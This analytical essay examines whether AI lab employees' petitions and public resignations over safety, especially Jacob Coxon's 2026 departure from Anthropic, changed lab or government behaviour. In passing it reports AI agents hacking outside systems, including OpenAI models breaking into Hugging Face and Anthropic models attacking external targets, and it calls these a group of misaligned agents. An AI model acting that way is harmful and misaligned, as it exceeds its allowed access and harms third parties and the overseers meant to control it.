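One of Mowshowitz's readers argued that staff letters work when they put pressure on management, as in 2023, when OpenAI's employees demanded that the board reinstate Altman. Those employees had threatened to resign, and their success suggests that staff have most influence when they can credibly threaten to leave. People who have already left can't make that threat. But the employees used it to restore a chief executive, not to make the lab more cautious. Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, said that public statements by insiders are very useful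 because they give officials political cover to act. A week after the petition appeared, Congressman Gottheimer (2026) backed it in a press release, *STATEMENT*, and called for mandatory rules.

The labs' record before the petition was mixed. In the AI Safety Index, a regular assessment by the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, and xAI failed. This is roughly what the selection argument predicts, since the companies with more worried staff did better. But the comparison covers only four companies, and worried people may prefer to work at the more careful ones. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause if their models became too dangerous. Those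 commitments were part of the kind of safety policy that 80,000 Hours had used as its example of good practice spreading.

The labs have since moved towards caution. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face break-in and that Anthropic did the same after its models hacked outside systems. Within nine hours on 12 September, Amodei, Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed a slower pace. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, reported that Amodei promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, and that Altman said OpenAI would follow. Elham Tabassi of Brookings told Huamani and Chan that the companies would still control such audits until they published firm terms.

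It is hard to give the petition much credit for this. The endorsements came days after Coxon's resignation. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) also points to public alarm and to legislators seeking votes before the midterm elections. Musk gave his endorsement too, although few if any of his own staff had signed the petition.

The government has done less than the signers asked. It finalised a voluntary framework for testing models in August but had still not published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). On 29 September it announced an executive order and an accord with the industry, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). In December, officials and company leaders set deadlines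 under the accord, including one to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). The accord is nonbinding and its signatories are all American companies, whereas the petition asked for an international effort.

### Staying but refusing capabilities work

Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the petition, has proposed a pledge for safety staff who stay. They would promise not to work on capabilities, and to take on a project, even one the company calls safety, only if they think it does more good than harm. They would acknowledge that capabilities work or fake safety work may be an easier route to promotion and respect, and commit to resisting that temptation. Gao later added a promise to stay in touch with people outside the labs whose views on safety the signer respects, and to let them criticise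 the signer's plans.

Gao has followed roughly these rules for five years at OpenAI. The rules prohibited improving reinforcement learning from human feedback but allowed studying how it goes wrong. Gao suspects that the average safety project at a lab does more harm than good, so changing job titles is not enough to meet the pledge.

Some critics said that safety staff enable capabilities work whatever their projects, and should quit. Another critic doubted that people would keep the pledge, since researchers have broken similar promises before and made excuses or said nothing. Another thought that refusing capabilities work was the wrong test, because someone can refuse it and still achieve nothing, or do a lot of good through a project that slightly improves a product. This critic proposed taking only projects close to the most useful thing one could do, after counting any harm from faster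 progress. One of Gao's supporters answered that people overestimate the good they do and underestimate the harm, so a rule biased against capabilities work would correct for that. The simpler rule also seems to protect better against capture, because an employee who has started to think like the company can justify almost any project as the most useful one available.

Others would let employees do capabilities work if they offset the harm by donating to AI safety, but they disagree widely about how much employees should give. One person guessed that it would have to be about 100 per cent of salary on average. Another proposed 10 per cent from everyone, and reckoned that the field spends about 1,000 times as much on capabilities as on safety and that this could cut the ratio to ten to one. That would work only if most capabilities spending went on pay, and a great deal of it goes on chips.

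Many objected to the very idea of offsetting harm with donations. No court would let a murderer offset the crime that way, they said, and no sum could make up for helping to end the world. A subtler objection was that lab safety staff who donate to safety groups are backing the same strategy twice, so if it is mistaken, the donation adds to the harm. Donors also have a reason to keep earning, and so to keep doing what the company asks. One commenter suggested that employees give everything they earn above about $100,000 a year to a random, ineffective charity. This would offset nothing, but it would remove most of their financial reason to stay.

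## What public resignations have achieved

An employee who resigns in public gives up influence inside the lab but may gain some outside it. AI companies have often warned that their technology could be catastrophic, and sceptics suspect they do this to make their products sound powerful. An employee who repeats the warning while holding company shares invites the same suspicion, but the warning is harder to dismiss as marketing if the employee gives up the shares and leaves.

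Giving up valuable shares to resign is what economists call a costly signal. It is good evidence of sincerity if insincere people would rarely make the same sacrifice. Suppose a listener thinks an alarmed employee is equally likely to be sincere or to be advertising. If 2 per cent of sincere employees would give up their shares to leave, but only 0.1 per cent of the advertisers would, seeing someone do it raises the probability of sincerity from 50 per cent to about 95 per cent. The 2 and 0.1 per cent figures are invented, and the result depends on the ratio between them. That ratio is much closer to 1 for people who have already collected their shares or have an equally good job waiting at a rival.

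A lone resignation, even a sincere one, is weak evidence of danger unless other people who have seen the same work agree. If one in a thousand of Anthropic's roughly 5,600 staff quit each year because they overestimated the danger, the company would lose five or six people annually even if its technology were perfectly safe.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Coxon was a 27-year-old pretraining researcher who had joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026. He later gave an interview to New York Magazine, which spoke to eight people who had left frontier labs. According to *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, a Chinese summary by 不懂经 (2026), he said the work at first felt much like other mathematical research, and he was happy to leave the philosophy and strategy to others. By the end he was frightened of the models he expected to train next.

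On the evening of 8 September he announced on X that he had resigned that day. He accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. He thought OpenAI's staff had not really absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were racing to get there first because they believed no rival would be as careful. He also wrote that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, according to Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives*.

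In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would force it to cut corners. He also thought colleagues were sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI and China, and that this helped them justify pressing on.

Coxon left after four months, two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested. Nolan reported that Anthropic hoped to list on the stock market as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so Coxon could have made a lot of money by waiting. Coxon told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up" Anthropic's valuation. He kept his OpenAI shares, so he could still profit when people think AI is powerful, but the ban he proposed would probably make those shares less valuable. He also said he was leaving the industry altogether, according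 to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, so he was not giving up Anthropic shares to get another lab's.

Coxon's appeal to other researchers was vaguer than many reports of it. Forlini (2026) gives the fullest version in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*. Coxon urged lab researchers "to consider what the next few years will actually feel like". He asked if they wanted to "kick off a superintelligent RL run without a rigorous understanding of its mind" (RL, or reinforcement learning, trains a model by trial and error using rewards). He also asked whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway", or "take this moment to call for different conditions". Nolan read this as a call to follow Coxon's lead, but Coxon never plainly told anyone to quit.

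### The colleagues who agreed and stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of that within the next decade above 10 per cent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that the more senior employees are, the more concerned they are. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

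These replies show that others agree, which a lone resignation does not. Like the July petition, they are also some evidence against Elmore's claim that lab jobs keep people quiet. But Anthropic has always advertised its concern about AI risk, so it may tolerate such candour more easily than criticism of a particular product or manager.

Hubinger's estimate would not have surprised many specialists. In a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers, which Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 per cent when asked about losing control of advanced AI. In the post, Coxon mostly told the public what many people in the field already thought.

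The replies did not convince everyone. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026), who writes about AI research, accepts that Coxon was sincere and that a substantial group of lab employees shared his views. But he describes people at the labs, especially Anthropic, as working with a "religious energy" that distorts their forecasts. If he is right, agreement among Anthropic employees is weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached the same view separately. He also doubts that AI will improve itself as quickly as people at the labs expect, because people will still have to build models and decide how to use scarce resources. In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, Hamiel (2026) calls the extinction claim "absolutely preposterous".

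### The complaint that he gave no specifics

Other critics questioned what anyone could do with Coxon's warning, without addressing whether he was right. Forlini complained that Coxon named no project to shut down, no law to pass and no instance of managers ignoring a warning sign. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting" and predicted that public fear without evidence would lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was not really blowing the whistle, because he had revealed nothing about either company that was not already public.

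The complaint is mostly fair, although the temporary ban was at least a proposal. Coxon could hardly have published internal emails without legal risk, and he said he had seen no safety breach at Anthropic to report. He objected to the whole enterprise, which he thought too dangerous even when the people running it follow their own rules. Forlini thought the lack of detail had one advantage, since other employees may find it easier to speak up if they don't think they need proof.

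### Why so many people saw it

Coxon's post had 169 million views by 13 September, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), from a software blog. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with two earlier resignation posts. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Coxon was less senior than Leike or Sharma, and his message was much the same as theirs.

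Giving up the shares can't explain much of the difference, because the post had passed 100 million views overnight, before Axios published its interview about the equity the next day. Planning explains part of it. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with The Wall Street Journal, published 18 minutes before his thread, and Lambert suspects that he had also asked AI safety groups to amplify the thread. But Lambert thinks nobody involved expected it to spread so far. The paddo post credits the replies from Anthropic staff, which made one person's claim more like a disclosure.

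Public opinion had also changed. By September, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and people were angry about data centres. Lichtenberg cites polls in which 71 per cent or more opposed one being built nearby, and dates the turn in opinion to February and March 2026, just as Sharma was leaving. He also warns about availability cascades, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so 169 million views are not evidence that Coxon was more right than Sharma.

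### What followed, and what would have happened anyway

Amodei called for a slower pace four days after Coxon resigned, but the resignation may not have prompted the call, because senior people at the labs were already moving toward that view. Two days before the resignation, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a post that favoured voluntary slowing and binding rules. Hours before the resignation, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, wrote of wondering for the first time whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

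Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind: AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and the Hugging Face attack showed what a large group of misaligned agents could do. Both predate the resignation. He also wrote that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had then. Anthropic probably took more than four days to decide to let outside evaluators in. Still, chief executives have little reason to say that a departing employee forced them to act, and the uproar may well have affected when Amodei published and how strongly he put his case.

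The day after the essay appeared, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". They still disagreed about the remedy. Coxon had raised a possible ban on improving capabilities, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

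Politicians reacted to Coxon quickly. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning "out-of-control" model development. Senator Bernie Sanders responded the next day by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). He was already drafting one, so Coxon gave him only an occasion to announce it. The White House's accord with the industry three weeks later falls well short of a pause.

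The next prominent resignation came in October, when David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic. He had led the writing of the safety reports that accompany the company's major launches. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI works by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as its systems become more capable. Robinson was more specific than Coxon about what to do instead. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants by planning slowly and building in layers of backup, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. According to Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026), OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving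 its live monitoring of models.

That same week, OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had failed the company's own safety tests, which was reason enough to shelve it even without a resignation, though managers may find it easier to cancel a launch when the public is already alarmed.

Coxon therefore most clearly affected what people said. Hubinger, Marks and several of the politicians were answering him directly. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #81*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, that public attention to AI risk surged after his post and rose further when the chief executives called for a slowdown. There is much less reason to think he changed how any lab trains its models.

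### Earlier departures

Most of the best-known earlier leavers did not do capabilities work.

| Who left | Job | Stated reason | What they did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Google, May 2023 | Neural network research | To speak freely about AI's dangers | Retired from industry and became a public advocate |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, April 2024 | Governance and forecasting | Lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly | Founded a nonprofit that forecasts AI |
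| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Co-led long-term safety research | Products came before safety | Joined Anthropic |
| Steven Adler, OpenAI, November 2024 | Safety research | Alarm at the pace of the race | Wrote independently about AI safety |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Led safeguards research | "The world is in peril" | Planned to study poetry |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, February 2026 | Economics and policy research | Advertising in ChatGPT | Returned to academic work and writing |

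Only Hinton had spent his career making neural networks more capable, and he was 75 when he left. The other five departures took little labour away from capabilities work, although they may have left the companies somewhat less cautious. Safety staff are probably more likely to resign publicly because their job is to think about the danger and they notice when managers overrule them. This makes Coxon unusual, and closer to the kind of person most people calling for resignations want to reach.

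The reasons for resigning also vary. Hitzig objected to a business decision that she feared would lead OpenAI to exploit what users confide to its chatbot; her objection was not about extinction risk. According to 不懂经, some of the eight people New York Magazine interviewed feared losing control of AI, but others opposed military work or thought they could study unemployment better from outside. The number of resignations is therefore a poor measure of how many insiders expect a catastrophe.

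Axios noted that other researchers, particularly from Google, had resigned over safety after years of work, and presumably after their shares had vested. They may have been sincere, but their resignations were weaker evidence of it because they probably gave up less money. Kokotajlo is the main exception apart from Coxon. When he left OpenAI, the company asked him to sign an agreement not to criticise it and threatened to take away his vested shares if he refused. He refused, although he estimated that the shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

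After Vox reported the terms in May 2024, Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by them and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Within days, the company dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promises not to criticise it. Kokotajlo kept his shares. In June, he and other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter warning about advanced AI and asking for the freedom to criticise their companies (Burga, 2024, *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*).

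Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI is probably the clearest case of a resignation changing what a lab does. Within days of the publicity, OpenAI withdrew the clause he had refused to accept, which it had shown no sign of doing before. The reporters who obtained the documents deserve much of the credit, as do other former employees who spoke to them. The case also supports Forlini's point about specifics, because there was a document to publish and a problem the company could fix quickly. The change reduced the financial risk of speaking out for people who left OpenAI later, but it did not slow AI development.

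### Leaving one lab for another

Some departures over safety have added to the race. The most important came in 2021, when Amodei and other OpenAI staff left and founded Anthropic, which has presented itself as the more responsible company ever since. Five years later it was competing with OpenAI for customers, researchers and investors, and Coxon was accusing both of gambling with people's lives. He described Anthropic's staff as thinking they must build the technology because nobody else will do it responsibly, which is close to the argument for founding the company.

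Amodei defends the decision to leave OpenAI and found Anthropic as a "race to the top", in which a careful company succeeds commercially and forces its rivals to compete on safety. The safety policies that other labs wrote after Anthropic's are some evidence for this. But a new frontier lab also gives every other lab another competitor to fear, and Anthropic's staff now cite competition from other labs as a reason to keep building. Nobody knows how fast OpenAI would have moved if Anthropic's founders had stayed.

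Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, also left in May 2024 after disputes over safety. He founded Safe Superintelligence, whose only planned product is superintelligence, the technology that people calling for resignations want to prevent. He and Leike had led OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligent AI, and OpenAI dissolved it when they left. Leike then led similar research at Anthropic. In January 2026 Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's research on how its models should respond to users in emotional distress, joined him there.

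Leaving one lab for another can still do some good if the new employer gives safety researchers more computing power or listens to them more. But it leaves the old lab with fewer employees who are worried about safety and helps the new one recruit. A researcher who exchanges one lab's pay and shares for another's also gives up little, which makes the warning less credible.
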